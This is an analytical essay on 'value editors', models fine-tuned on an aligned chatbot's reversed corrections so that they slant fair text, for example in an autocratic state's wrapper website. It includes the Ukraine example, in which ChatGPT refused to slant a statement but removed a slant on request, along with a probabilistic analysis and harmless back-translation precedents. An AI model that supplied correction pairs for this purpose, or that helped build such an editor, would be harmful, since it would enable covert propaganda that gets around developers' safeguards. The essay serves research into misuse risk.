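# Training value-inverting text editors on the corrections of aligned language models

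## What a value editor is and where the idea came from

A value editor is a language model trained to change the values a text expresses and leave everything else alone. Given an even-handed news item about a strike, it might return the same item with the same dates and figures, tilted towards the employer. West and Aydin introduced the name in *The AI Alignment Paradox* (2024). They suggested collecting the corrections that a well-behaved chatbot makes to slanted text, then training a second model to make those edits in reverse. Robert West works at EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne, and Roland Aydin at Hamburg University of Technology. Their suggestion is uncomfortable because the chatbot does nothing wrong in producing the pairs of slanted and corrected text, since it only makes text fairer.

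### Aligned models and fine-tuning

*From Model Training to Model Raising* (Aydin, Cyron and colleagues, 2025) describes the two phases of building a chatbot. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous body of raw text, which makes it a very powerful autocomplete tool. Post-training turns that tool into something that can hold a conversation, reinforces the behaviour the developer wants and suppresses the rest. An aligned model follows its developer's values after post-training. Asked for an insulting letter to a noisy neighbour, it will typically offer a firm and polite one.

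In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) lists training on people's preferences between answers and training on feedback that a model generates from written principles as post-training methods. Großmann points out that with every method, the model must generalise from a finite set of examples to situations that were not in its training.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, more specific set of examples. A cookery publisher, for instance, might fine-tune a general model on its archive so that it writes recipes in the house style. Anyone with modest resources can fine-tune an open model, which is one whose internal numbers are public. A value editor would be an open model fine-tuned on a chatbot's corrections and separate from that chatbot.

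### Rewriting as a research task

Computer scientists were training models to rewrite text long before chatbots became popular. They call the general task text style transfer, which means changing one attribute of a text, such as politeness or tone, while keeping its content. *Text Style Transfer* (Mukherjee and Dušek, 2024) gives the example of turning "The kid is freaking out" into "That child is distressed." It formally defines the task as taking a text *x* in a style *S* and producing a new text in a different style *S′* with the same style-independent content. It also defines the reverse transformation, from *S′* to *S*, and treats neither direction as the proper one.

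The simplest way to teach a model such a rewrite is with paired data, meaning matching versions of a text from before and after an edit. *Text Style Transfer* (2020), an earlier review of the field, illustrates formality with a friend's "let's hang out on Sunday afternoon!" and the office equivalent, "We will arrange a meeting on Sunday afternoon". Given enough pairs, a model learns to produce one version from the other, much as it would learn to translate between languages. But pairs are scarce, and Mukherjee and Dušek call getting enough suitable ones for each attribute the biggest challenge in the field. Many researchers have worked on methods that don't need them.

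Two kinds of style transfer matter most for value editors. Detoxification rewrites abusive wording as civil wording, and *SynthDetoxM* (2025) defines it as also keeping the text fluent and close to its original meaning. "This idiotic manual is useless" might become "This manual is not helpful." Neutralization rewrites opinionated wording as impartial wording, so that "the museum's magnificent new wing opened in May" loses its "magnificent". The standard collection of pairs for neutralization comes from *Automatically Neutralizing Subjective Bias in Text* (2019). Before chatbots could supply such corrections, it gathered 180,000 pairs of biased and neutralized sentences from public edits that Wikipedia's volunteers had made to enforce the encyclopedia's neutral point of view rule.

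Value editing fits this family somewhat awkwardly. A good rewrite has to reach the target style, preserve the content and read fluently. Mukherjee and Dušek note that higher measured success on style tends to come with worse content preservation, because the two are hard to separate. One of their examples turns tasteless food into delicious food, which changes the claim about the food. Slanted political writing often presents the same problem. Whether a leader started a war or was pushed into it is a question of fact and blame, not just tone, so "change the values and leave the rest alone" is a less exact instruction than it sounds.

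### Earlier warnings

The idea that a correcting tool could be run in reverse predates West and Aydin's proposal. The ethics statement in *Towards Robust and Semantically Organised Latent Representations for Unsupervised Text Style Transfer* (2022) gives rewriting non-toxic text as toxic as an example of how someone could abuse any style-transfer model. *DiffuDetox* (2023), which introduced a detoxifier, says the system could hypothetically turn harmless sentences into toxic ones, but that how well this would work needs investigation. In *A Survey of Text Style Transfer* (2024), Mukherjee, Lango and colleagues worry more about commercial and political abuse, with dishonest sellers flipping the sentiment of reviews and automated accounts tailoring their persuasion to each audience.

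Some researchers think the danger from their own tools is small. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026) lists reversing its method as a possible misuse, but suggests that this would gain anyone little because the method applies to raw text-completion models. None of these warnings includes a measurement. They are short risk statements of the kind that authors in this field now routinely add to their papers, and they show only that researchers were already aware of the idea.

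West and Aydin added that the missing pairs could come from the aligned chatbots that companies offer to the public. They argued that these chatbots become a better source of pairs as alignment improves.

### The proposal

Their proposal is part of a larger argument, the "AI alignment paradox" of the title, which holds that the better developers align a model with their values, the easier they may make it for an adversary to turn it towards opposing ones. On this view, a model has to know what is bad in order to know what is good. Alignment training sharpens the distinction between the two and separates it from everything else the model has learned, which may make the distinction easier to reverse.

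West and Aydin sketch three routes to flipping it. An adversary who can reach a model's internals can shift its internal state, or fine-tune it, so that its answers lean the other way. An adversary without that access can work on the input, pressing the model through its prompt to take on a character with different values. The third route is the value editor, and it leaves both the model and the prompt as they were. The chatbot answers normally, and a separate model then rewrites the answer. (Add-on models that rewrite another model's answers already exist for benign purposes; *Aligner* (2024) describes one that corrects them.)

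An adversary needs pairs of fair and slanted texts to train the editor. A well-aligned model will decline a request to slant a fair text, but if asked to remove the slant from a slanted one, it will readily make a corrective edit, which is a rewrite that removes bias or abuse and keeps the rest of the meaning. Requests for corrective edits don't look suspicious, because teachers, moderators and newspaper editors have good reasons to make them.

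The article's example is about the war in Ukraine. ChatGPT refused to rewrite a plain statement that Putin had begun a military operation into one that justified the attack. But when it was given a sentence that presented Putin as provoked and asked to remove the justification, it complied and returned the plain statement. The adversary now has both versions, the pair that the refusal was supposed to keep from them.

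The chatbot edits in the forward direction, turning the adversary's slanted text, the seed text, into a fair one. The value editor is trained in the reverse direction, with the fair text as its input and the seed text as the output it learns to produce. West and Aydin argue that, with many such pairs, an adversary could fine-tune one of the many capable open models to "translate" from fair to slanted, much as one would train it to translate from French to English. Whether an edit can be reversed this way is a separate theoretical question.

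Starting from seed texts also means that the adversary doesn't have to describe the target values to the chatbot, according to a footnote in the paper. The seed texts already express those values, and an adversary who wants a different slant only has to supply different texts.

They also say that the method yields arbitrarily many pairs. This is slightly overstated, because the pairs are made from seed texts and can only be as varied as the adversary's stock of slanted writing. That limit might matter to a lone individual, but it hardly constrains a state broadcaster with years of archives.

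The paradox depends on the quality of the corrections. A poorly aligned model might miss half the slant or also tidy the prose, so its pairs would teach the editor incomplete or unrelated changes. West and Aydin expect a better-aligned model to correct more readily and precisely, so that each pair isolates the change in values more cleanly. If they are right, progress in alignment would strengthen the tool that undoes it. The developer could not fix this by training the chatbot further, because the editor runs separately from it.

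### The "lazy evil" scenario

The article argues that rogue actors might edit a chatbot's answers, rather than have an open model write propaganda from scratch, because editing costs less. They could use the most powerful commercial models for the knowledge, reasoning and fluent prose, and change only the values at the end. West and Aydin call this "lazy evil". This part of the argument is a little weaker now because open models are much closer to the best commercial models than they were in 2024, but a gap remains.

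Their example is an autocratic state that cannot afford to train a chatbot and blocks a foreign one. The state sets up a wrapper website that looks like a chatbot. When a citizen types in a question, the site forwards it to the blocked chatbot, passes the ordinary answer through the value editor and shows the citizen the result. If the question is about fixing a bicycle, the answer should come through unchanged. If it is about the war, the citizen reads the government's version, in the same helpful voice and with the same surrounding detail.

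The company behind the chatbot would see very little of this, because the slanting happens on a computer it does not control. It receives requests only while the adversary is collecting corrections and each time the website relays a question, and these requests can look entirely ordinary.

*The AI Alignment Paradox*, the journal version of the article, defines "misalign" in a footnote as realigning a model to opposing values and endorses neither side, to keep readers from taking the scenario as a story about good models and bad governments. Another footnote concedes that the split into good and bad is a simplification, since different groups of users hold opposing values. For a value editor, "fair" text is whatever the aligned model has learned to produce, so the method works the same way whoever uses it. If a government had aligned a chatbot to its own official line, dissidents could in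 principle collect that chatbot's "corrections" and train an editor to put the censored view back. Even the plain sentence in the Ukraine example is disputable, because "military operation" is close to the Russian government's own term for what most of the world calls an invasion.

### From preprint to article, and the missing test

The first preprint came out in May 2024 under the title *There and Back Again*. It stated that the better we align models, "the easier we make it" for adversaries to misalign them, and that this paradox "poses a real practical threat". Both claims are softer in the revised preprint, which has "the easier we may make it" and "We think it poses" such a threat, but the caption of the main figure still lacks the "may".

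*The AI alignment paradox* (West and Aydin, 2025), which discusses the value editor, is a three-page article labelled "Opinion". It was published on 1 March 2025 in *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine for computing professionals. Its only evidence for the value editor is the exchange with ChatGPT about Ukraine, in which the model refused one request and granted its mirror image. West and Aydin did not report how often this happens, collect a dataset or train an editor. They closed by asking other researchers to investigate the paradox systematically.

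Nobody seems to have tested the value editor end to end. Such a test would gather corrections from an aligned model, train a second model on the reversed pairs, and measure whether that model slants fair texts it has never seen while keeping the rest of their meaning. To test the paradox as well, it would have to compare editors trained on the corrections of better- and worse-aligned models. Searches of arXiv and the web in early December 2026 found no such test, though they did not cover news reports and could not have found private work. Later papers still cite the idea as an argument, including one by Großmann in November 2026 and one by Aydin, West and colleagues.

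Two 2026 papers report related experiments. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* covers the first of the three routes, tampering with the model itself. It fine-tuned open models on insecure computer code, which can make a model misbehave in unrelated areas too, and found that models with stronger initial alignment deteriorated more (a correlation of −0.60). The paradox predicts this pattern, but a model that starts with a high score also has further to fall, and only 2 of the 12 open models showed the broad misbehaviour consistently. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, by Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, covers harvesting. Its experiment did not involve edits or values, but it found that harmless answers from a safeguarded model could teach an open model some of the hazardous chemistry it lacked.

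The most closely related work is probably Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025), *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›*. They wanted more training data for detoxifiers, so they had open models, altered to comply, do the reverse of detoxification and write toxic counterparts to neutral sentences. The models partly succeeded, but they repeated the same few insults, and detoxifiers trained on the resulting pairs did worse than one trained on pairs with human-written abuse. No model in the study learned to slant text from an aligned model's corrections. The weakness in the generated text might also not carry over to a value editor, because the slanted half of each training pair would be the adversary's own seed text, which a person may well have written.

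## The theoretical case: when an edit can be run backwards

An aligned model could usually have produced the same fair sentence from many different slanted ones. We can use probability theory to predict which of these a value editor will learn to prefer, and the prediction depends more on the adversary's seed texts than on the aligned model.

### Correction as a noisy channel

In information theory, a noisy channel is anything that takes in a message and passes on an altered version, such as a crackling telephone line. The listener has to infer the most likely original from the altered version. *Tackling Sequence to Sequence Mapping Problems with Neural Networks* (2018) says that Warren Weaver suggested treating translation this way, and that the approach dominated machine translation for decades after researchers revived it in the 1990s. Such a system treats a French sentence as a garbled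 English one and searches for the original English. *A Probabilistic Formulation of Unsupervised Text Style Transfer* (2020) drew on the same idea for text style transfer.

For a value editor, the channel is the aligned model, which takes a slanted text *s* and outputs a fair text *f*. Let P(s) be the share of seeds that are *s*, and P(f|s) the probability that the model turns *s* into *f*. In a large collection, the pair (*s*, *f*) appears with frequency P(f|s) · P(s).

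Training shows the editor a fair text and adjusts it to give a higher probability to the slanted text from the same pair. Formally, it minimises the average of −log q(s|f), where q is the editor's own probability. For any particular *f*, that average is lowest when q matches the true proportions of the seed texts that lie behind *f*. Bayes' rule gives those proportions:

P(s|f) = P(f|s) · P(s) / P(f)

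P(f) is how often *f* appears among all the corrections. It is the same for every candidate *s*, so P(s|f) is proportional to P(f|s) · P(s). The editor will favour slanted texts that are common among the seeds and that the aligned model tends to turn into *f*.

*Generalizing Back-Translation in Neural Machine Translation* (Graça, Kim and colleagues, 2019) splits the training objective in the same way for back-translation. That method makes training pairs by translating real target-language texts back into the source language. The real texts supply the equivalent of P(s), and the machine translator approximates the equivalent of P(f|s). A value editor uses seed texts in place of the target-language texts and an aligned model in place of the translator.

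As a harmless example of the formula, suppose someone wants an editor that turns plain film reviews into gushing ones. The seeds are 70% sentence A, "This film is a dazzling triumph!", and 30% sentence B, "I adored every second of this film!" The aligned model turns A into the plain sentence N, "This film is good", with probability 0.9, and B into N with probability 0.5. Otherwise it returns some other plain sentence.

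Of all the pairs, 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 link A with N, and 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 link B with N. So P(A|N) = 0.63/0.78 ≈ 0.81, and an ideal editor that receives N should produce A about four times in five. If we swap the seed shares but leave the aligned model unchanged, the two products become 0.27 and 0.35, and P(A|N) falls to 0.27/0.62 ≈ 0.44. The ideal editor should then produce B more often than A.

This doesn't quite match the idea of flipping good and bad, which West and Aydin (2024), in *There and Back Again*, call "sign-inversion". A value editor learns to imitate the seeds rather than to flip anything, and the aligned model's notion of bad matters only through what the model removes. If a gushing review met the model's standards and the model returned A unchanged, both halves of the pair would be identical and the editor would learn to copy. Even that dependence is weak, because a request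 can specify the slant to remove, as the request about Ukraine did.

The formula describes an ideal editor trained on unlimited pairs. Graça and colleagues point out that, in practice, back-translation usually gives each target text only one machine-made partner, though they expect this to matter less as the collection grows. A real editor would also start as an open model with existing tendencies, which would probably show most where there are few pairs.

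### Information that the correction removes

Thousands of different rave reviews could become "This film is good" after editing. That sentence doesn't show which review it came from, so an editor trained to reverse the change can only pick a likely original, however much training it gets.

In *Mitigating Paraphrase Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors via Paraphrase Inversion*, Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2024) measured how well a model can recover a text from its paraphrase. They wanted to identify machine-written text that someone had paraphrased to avoid detection, so they had three open models paraphrase Reddit comments and trained another model to restore the originals. They scored the results with BLEU, which measures how many word sequences two texts share, here on a scale from 0 to 100. For machine-written originals, the best of 100 attempts scored 51 on average. For human-written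 originals, the best of 100 scored 25, a single attempt scored 13, and the untouched paraphrase scored 8. The best-of-100 scores overstate how well the model could do in practice, because picking the best attempt requires having the original.

They give an example of why human writing is harder. GPT-4 paraphrased "HELLO WORLD" as "Greetings, Universe!", losing the capitals. A model that had never seen authors who write in capitals would have no basis for restoring them. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) found a related loss in research abstracts, where rewriting by a language model weakened the traces of an author's native language more than the change from one era to the next had. It treats this result as an upper bound because real authors rewrite more selectively.

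But an adversary can use any sentence with the right slant, so it doesn't need to recover the original text. The loss can even help, because an editor learns to add a quality only if the other half of its training pair lacks it. *Reformulating Unsupervised Style Transfer as Paraphrase Generation* (Krishna, Wieting and Iyyer, 2020) describes a harmless style-transfer system built on this principle. The system paraphrases stylised text, such as Shakespeare or tweets, into something plainer, then trains a model for each style to undo the paraphrase. A classifier identified the style of 88.9% of the original sentences but only 42.5% of the paraphrases. With a less thorough paraphraser, the finished system copied its input more and hit the target style less often.

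The loss matters more when the slant contains a claim. To turn "Putin initiated a military operation" into a sentence about provocation, the editor has to supply who did the provoking and how, because neither is in the fair sentence. If the seeds repeat the same accusation hundreds of times, the editor will probably supply that one. If they contain many different accusations, it has to guess and may attach one to the wrong event. I therefore expect a value editor to be better at stock phrases and familiar grievances than at specific allegations.

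### Corrections that change too much

The formula treats every difference between the two halves of a pair alike. If the aligned model removes the slant and also shortens the sentences, the editor will learn to add slant and lengthen sentences.

Models tend to change more than the user asked for. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) gave three commercial models 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written before ChatGPT existed. Even when asked for minimal edits, the models raised the number of adjectives by 40–87% and cut pronouns by 31–56%. Students revising their own essays typically changed any class of word by less than 5%. The models also pushed different essays in the same direction, towards support for self-driving cars. One model, asked only to fix the grammar, turned "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" into "the drawbacks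 do not outweigh the benefits".

An editor trained on such pairs in reverse would learn to cut adjectives and put pronouns back. It would probably learn this well because the change is so regular, whereas one-off changes would mostly act as noise. The citizen in West and Aydin's wrapper-website scenario would get an answer in a noticeably different voice, even to a question that had nothing to do with politics. These essays show that asking for a minimal edit doesn't guarantee one, but they don't show how large the effect would be for a value editor, since the models were revising students' arguments and nobody had asked them to remove a slant.

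### A mismatch between training and use

During training, the editor's input is slanted text that the aligned model has repaired, but in use it is an answer that the chatbot wrote from scratch. A repaired propaganda article probably keeps its original structure and subject matter, while a chatbot's answer might be a numbered list.

Machine translation has a similar problem. He, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Bridging the Data Gap between Training and Inference*, studied translation models trained only on machine-made inputs. Overall, these did about as well as models trained on human-made pairs, but they scored roughly 4 BLEU points higher on inputs that were themselves translations and roughly 4 points lower on text originally written in the source language. They also inserted content from their training data. Given a German sentence about German coal plants, one model wrote about "U.S."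 plants, because its training data was built from English target texts and was full of American subjects. A value editor might likewise insert a recurring villain from the seeds into a story about someone else.

The mismatch can also make an editor do too little. When Krishna and colleagues skipped the paraphrasing step and fed ordinary sentences straight to their reversing models, the share of outputs in the right style fell from 67.7% to 27.5% on a test of formality. The combined score for style, meaning and fluency fell from 45.5 to 20.7 on that test, and from 34.7 to 23.3 on Shakespeare. Meaning and fluency scores hardly dropped, so the models were mostly leaving the style alone. The much better results with paraphrasing suggest that the mismatch is a real problem but can be overcome. The mismatch may also be smaller for a value editor than for a translator, since the same chatbot could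 have written both the repaired texts and the answers.

A harder case is text that needs no slant. In West and Aydin's scenario, the editor must leave an answer about fixing a bicycle unchanged. If the seeds are all political, no such text appears among the corrections, so P(f) is zero and the formula gives no prediction. The editor's behaviour then depends on how it generalises. There is some reason to think it might make few changes, because the model that Rivera Soto and colleagues trained to undo paraphrases changed unparaphrased human text far less than paraphrased text. But that model could rely on the stylistic habits of paraphrasers, whereas a chatbot's answers about bicycles and about war share most of their style, so the editor would have less to distinguish them by.

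### Does better alignment make the attack easier?

The claim that better alignment helps the adversary is most convincing for tampering with a model's internals. West and Aydin imagine a strongly aligned model whose pro-Putin internal states are well separated from its neutral ones. An adversary can exploit this separation by adding one fixed offset, which moves the model from neutral to pro-Putin. In a weakly aligned model, the states overlap and the same offset often fails.

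A value editor never touches those internal states, so it needs a separate argument. West and Aydin argue that a better-aligned model corrects more willingly and more precisely. But willingness and precision are different properties, and both are easy to confuse with general writing skill, which tends to improve in the same model releases.

The model's willingness to make corrections affects which pairs the adversary gets. Suppose that the model in the film example refused half of all requests containing A. The pairs linking A with N would drop from 0.63 to 0.315, and P(A|N) from 0.81 to about 0.68. Refusals therefore make the editor less likely to produce the kinds of text the model refuses to correct, and a more willing model restores the adversary's intended mix. But a merely obedient model, without good values, would also comply with a request to make a text fairer. It would write the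 slanted version on request too, so nobody would need to train an editor on its corrections. An aligned model refuses that direct request, which explains why an adversary would bother with corrections but not why corrections would work.

Großmann discusses the paradox alongside a similar 2026 result by Mattsson and colleagues that doesn't rely on alignment. In their game-theoretic model, if an AI can't tell benign users from malicious ones, any advice that fully helps the benign user also helps the malicious one. On this view, a chatbot that is useful to a newspaper's copy desk is also useful to someone collecting pairs, whether or not alignment made it useful.

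The evidence on whether correction needs alignment or just competence is mixed. *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2023) varied model size and the amount of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains on people's preferences. Instructions to avoid bias worked best in the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, after the most RLHF. More RLHF lowered the bias score in every condition. This supports West and Aydin, at least for bias. But *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (2024) cites work from 2021 in which two much smaller models, T5-XL and GPT2-XL, could recognise undesired bias and reduce it on instruction. Those models predate chatbot-style alignment, so some of the skill evidently comes without it. Neither result is about rewriting a slanted article, which also requires leaving everything else unchanged.

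Better alignment has the best chance of helping the adversary by making corrections more precise, because a precise correction leaves less for the editor to undo. Rivera Soto and colleagues found GPT-4's paraphrases easier to reverse than those of the open models, with a best-of-100 score of 41 instead of 25, even though their reversing model had never trained on GPT-4's. They attribute this to GPT-4 keeping more of the original wording. The single-attempt scores support that explanation, since reversal added about 5 points in both cases, from 8 to 13 for the open models and from 21 to 26 for GPT-4. The lighter edits gave the reversing model a better starting point, but did not make it noticeably better at restoring what had changed. GPT-4 is also a more capable model in general, so its lighter edits are not evidence about the effect of alignment.

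The gains also have a limit. If the model in the film example turned both A and B into N every time, P(A|N) would be 0.70, which is A's share of the seeds. The editor would then reproduce the adversary's mix, and further improvements to the aligned model could not make the match any closer.

Translation research suggests that a system can get close to such a ceiling with an imperfect model. In Fadaee and Monz's *Back-Translation Sampling by Targeting Difficult Words in Neural Machine Translation* (2018), extra training pairs with machine-made inputs raised a translation model's score from 25.6 to 27.5, while pairs with human-made inputs raised it to 28.1, so a reasonably good model provided about three quarters of the possible gain. *On Synthetic Data for Back Translation* (2023) explains why lower-quality inputs can sometimes train a better translation model than higher-quality ones, partly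 because an input's value also depends on how likely it is as ordinary source-language text. Quality does matter up to a point, and Graça and colleagues cite several studies in which a better back-translation model led to a better final system. But if a chatbot already corrects competently, making it more aligned may give an adversary little further help.

Better alignment might even make the pairs less useful. West and Aydin assume that the ideal correction is a minimal edit. A conscientious model might instead add context, such as a note that most governments reject the text's claim, or it might decline to correct a piece of propaganda and write a new account. If it adds context, the reversed editor learns to delete context. A propagandist may be satisfied with that, but it is a cruder tool than one that changes only the values. If the model writes a new account, the two texts may share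 little beyond their subject, and the editor learns to write new propaganda on a topic, which removes most of the advantage of keeping the chatbot's answer. Whether alignment produces minimal or expansive edits depends on what the developer trains for.

The theory therefore supports a weaker claim than the paradox. Aligning a model more closely does not prevent this misuse, because the developer wants the model to make the correction. Whether alignment makes the misuse easier is an empirical question that would require comparing equally skilled models that differ only in their alignment training.

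### Building values in from the start

West and Aydin returned to the problem with three co-authors in the "model raising" proposal, dated June 2025 and posted that November. They compare today's alignment to "putting lipstick on a pig" because developers leave values to post-training, and they cite the paradox as one reason they think today's models are easy to misalign. They propose rewriting the training text so that the model learns knowledge and values together from the start of training.

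Much of the proposal concerns point of view. Ordinary training text comes from countless authors, and a model can take on the persona of any of them. Under model raising, the text would be framed as the experience of a single "I", who might say that it is reading *Moby Dick* today before the novel begins. A lesson on forestry would come from a kind grandfather who also talks about stewardship. The material would run from simple to complex, with plain definitions of honesty long before dilemmas in journalism or medicine. Existing chatbots would rewrite the text, which would be an enormous job. The hope is that skills and values would become hard to separate, so that a model could not easily use its skills against its values.

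The paper reports no experiments and offers the idea only as something to consider. If the idea worked, it would apply most directly to the other two routes in the original article, since a model with one stable character should be harder to push into a hostile persona, and entangled values should be harder to shift from inside. The paper doesn't discuss external editors, and it is hard to see how the idea would stop one. A raised model would presumably still remove the slant from a text on request, and the adversary would still train a different model on the results.

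Model raising might help in two ways. First, the editor has to start from an open model, and a raised one might resist learning to slant text. That would only work if every capable open model were raised, and people have already downloaded conventional ones. Second, the paradox assumes that alignment isolates good and bad from everything else, whereas model raising aims to entangle them. If a raised model could not change the values in a text without also changing its facts and style, its corrections would make poor training pairs, but they would also be much less useful to people who ask for them honestly.

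## Experiments that reverse harmless edits

The method that a value editor would use predates West and Aydin. When a task is hard in one direction and easy in the other, researchers often have a machine do the easy direction many times, swap the input and output of each example, and train a model on the hard direction. A footnote in the first preprint cites earlier uses in machine translation, information extraction and humour. The translation results are very good, but the one known attempt to train a joke writer this way produced a model that mostly copied its input.

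### Back-translation

Translation systems learn from sentences that people have translated, but text in a single language is far more plentiful. In *Improving Neural Machine Translation Models with Monolingual Data*, Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) used such text to improve an English-to-German system. They translated 3.6 million German news sentences into English by machine and added the resulting pairs to 4.2 million human-translated ones. Only the English input in the new pairs was machine-made, so the system still learned to produce genuine German sentences.

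This raised the system's BLEU score by 2.8 to 3.4 points, and the same method in the other direction gained 3.6 to 3.7. When Sennrich and colleagues paired the German sentences with a dummy word instead of a translation, the gain was at most 1 point. The system therefore needed a real sentence to read, but that sentence didn't have to be very good. They made the English half with three systems whose scores spanned 6 BLEU points, and the final translators differed by only 0.6 to 0.7 points.

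If this also holds for a value editor, mediocre corrections would work nearly as well as excellent ones as training data. That is another reason to doubt that better alignment makes the attack much easier.

Edunov, Ott and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Back-Translation at Scale*, used the same method with 226 million German sentences. Their system scored 35 BLEU on a standard test, compared with 33.3 for DeepL, a commercial translator. They also started from 640,000 human-made pairs and added more German sentences, once with human-made English inputs and once with machine-made ones. The machine-made inputs gave 83% of the improvement that the human-made ones gave on news, and 67% on a more mixed set of texts.

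More surprisingly, noisy inputs worked better than clean ones. When each German sentence was paired with its most likely English translation, 24 million extra pairs raised the average score from 31.0 to about 31.8. When the machine instead picked words at random in proportion to their probability, the score rose to 33.5, even though this produced mistakes such as a "Mr President" that was not in the German. Deleting, blanking out and shuffling words in the most likely translations raised the score to 33.4.

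Edunov and colleagues think that the tidy translations were too regular for the system to learn much from them. Measured with a simple language model, they were slightly more predictable than human English and far more predictable than the untidy versions. But the tidy translations worked better when only 80,000 human-made pairs were available and the machine translations were poor.

A chatbot's corrections are probably also tidier than human writing. But I wouldn't conclude from this experiment that sloppy corrections are harmless, because the damage was random and the system could learn nothing from it. An aligned model's unwanted changes often follow a pattern, so an editor would learn to undo them along with the slant.

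### Natural and machine-made inputs

The standard tests of back-translation had a problem because many of their source sentences had been translated from the target language, so the system was translating them back into their original language. *Domain, Translationese and Noise in Synthetic Data for Neural Machine Translation* (Bogoychev and Sennrich, 2019) separated these from sentences originally written in the source language. In its French-to-English tests, back-translation raised scores by about 4 BLEU points on average when the French was itself a translation and lowered them by about 1 point when the text was originally written in French.

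The automatic score seems a bad sign for a value editor, which would face the same mismatch between training and use, but human raters did not see the damage that the score suggested. Bogoychev and Sennrich asked four English speakers to rate the translations from 1 to 5. On genuine French, the speakers rated the back-translation system about as accurate as the one without it (4.15 and 4.18) and more fluent (4.05 and 3.87).

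The two kinds of input differ partly in style and partly in subject matter. Translated text tends to be simpler and to carry traces of the other language. French newspapers cover Quebec's local elections, while English ones mostly cover American and international news. Bogoychev and Sennrich trained a system to guess where a sentence came from. It was right 69% of the time on test sentences that were all either genuine French or human translations, so clumsy machine output can't have been the only clue.

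They also compared back-translation with forward translation, in which the input is genuine and the machine writes the output. For Finnish to English, a 9-point improvement in the machine that made the inputs raised the final score by only 1.1 points, while a 6-point improvement in the machine that made the outputs raised it by 2. Errors in the outputs a model is trained on do more harm than errors in the inputs. Very poor inputs still do harm, however. For Estonian, replacing an input system that scored only 12 BLEU with one that scored 18 raised the final score by 4.7.

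### Extracting facts from text

Information extraction turns text into a list of facts that a database can store. *Exploiting Asymmetry for Synthetic Training Data Generation* (Josifoski, Šakota and colleagues, 2023), which West co-wrote, studies a version that uses entries from Wikidata, a public database. Each fact has three parts, such as a person, "place of birth" and a city. GPT-3.5 could not extract these facts reliably because it lacked information about which names Wikidata uses, but it could easily write a sentence from a given list of facts.

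Josifoski and colleagues therefore chose the facts first, had a GPT-3.5 model write 1.8 million short texts expressing them, and trained two small models, called SynthIE, to go from text to facts. This order also let them include many rare kinds of fact that existing data neglected. West and Aydin describe the same advantage for an adversary, who controls the editor's values by choosing the seed texts.

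They measured success with F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines the share of extracted facts that are right with the share of the text's facts that the model finds. An earlier model of the same size, trained on existing data, scored 34.6, and SynthIE scored 91.4. When every kind of fact counted equally, however rare, the scores were 13.9 and 93.1. The training texts were flawed. In a check of 50 texts written by the model that produced the training texts, only 57% of the facts expressed were on the intended list, and 30% of the intended facts were missing.

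These gains come from a test in which a closely related model had also generated the texts. On 360 hand-checked passages from the existing data, the small SynthIE model scored 48.1 and the earlier model scored 62.2. A SynthIE model more than three times as large scored 61.3, nearly matching the earlier model. When every kind of fact counted equally, the small SynthIE model and the earlier model scored about the same, and the larger SynthIE model scored much higher.

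Josifoski and colleagues partly blame the test, which favours a few common kinds of fact that appeared often in the earlier model's training data. They also found a weakness in their own training data, where every text could be turned into database entries. Ordinary text contains sentences such as "He plays the guitar", which doesn't say who "he" is. SynthIE had never learned to skip such sentences, so it made up entries for them.

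A value editor trained only on texts that once had a slant could have the same problem, and might add politics to the answer about fixing a bicycle. Also training it on harmless texts that need no edit would presumably help, and Josifoski and colleagues suggest covering such cases in their own data.

### Similes

*Generating similes effortlessly like a Pro* (Chakrabarty, Muresan and Peng, 2020) is probably the best harmless precedent, though the footnote doesn't mention it. Chakrabarty and her colleagues wanted a model that turns plain sentences into vivid ones. They collected 87,843 sentences containing "like a" from Reddit and automatically replaced each comparison with a property that people associate with the thing named, using another model to supply the property. For example, "Love is like a unicorn" became "Love is rare". They then trained a model on the reversed pairs, with the plain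 sentence as input and the simile as output.

The automatic edits were crude. One changed "stormed through like a charging bull" to "stormed through fast", which loses the size and the danger. Yet the trained model did well on 150 unedited plain sentences written by people. Raters gave its similes 3.32 out of 5 for overall quality, compared with 3.54 and 3.44 for two writers with literary training. The same base model scored 2.61 without training on the pairs. In direct comparisons, the trained model's similes beat the first writer's 33% of the time and lost 55% of the time. Against the second writer's, they won 41% of the time and lost 50%.

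This study includes nearly every step that a test of a value editor would need: genuine target texts, a machine that removes one quality, a model trained in reverse, and a trial on new human writing. Its task was much easier, though, because the test sentences all ended in an adjective or adverb, which showed where the simile should go. A political slant can be in a verb, in the order of events or in what the writer leaves out.

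### Removing jokes

West had worked on reversed edits for years before the paradox article. West and Horvitz (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Satire, or "Paper on Computational Humor Accepted despite Making Serious Advances"*, wanted pairs of funny and serious headlines that were otherwise nearly identical. Taking the joke out of a finished headline is much easier than making a serious headline funny, which few people can do. Even *The Onion*, an American satirical newspaper, prints fewer than 3% of the headlines that its writers propose each week.

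So they built an online game, Unfun.me. A player received a headline from *The Onion* and changed as few words as possible to make it pass for real news. "God diagnosed with bipolar disorder", for example, became "Bob Dylan diagnosed with bipolar disorder". Other players then judged whether the result was real. The reward was

R = √(r · s)

where r is how serious the other players found the new headline, from 0 to 1, and s is its similarity to the original, also from 0 to 1. Because the formula multiplies the two, a player who left the joke in or wrote an unrelated headline earned almost nothing.

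Players produced 2,801 edited versions of 1,191 headlines, and a third of the edited versions changed only one word. The easier task was still hard. Of the 1,806 edited headlines with at least two ratings, only 654 (36%) passed as serious with most of their raters. West and Horvitz already imagined using what they learned about such pairs to turn real headlines into satirical ones.

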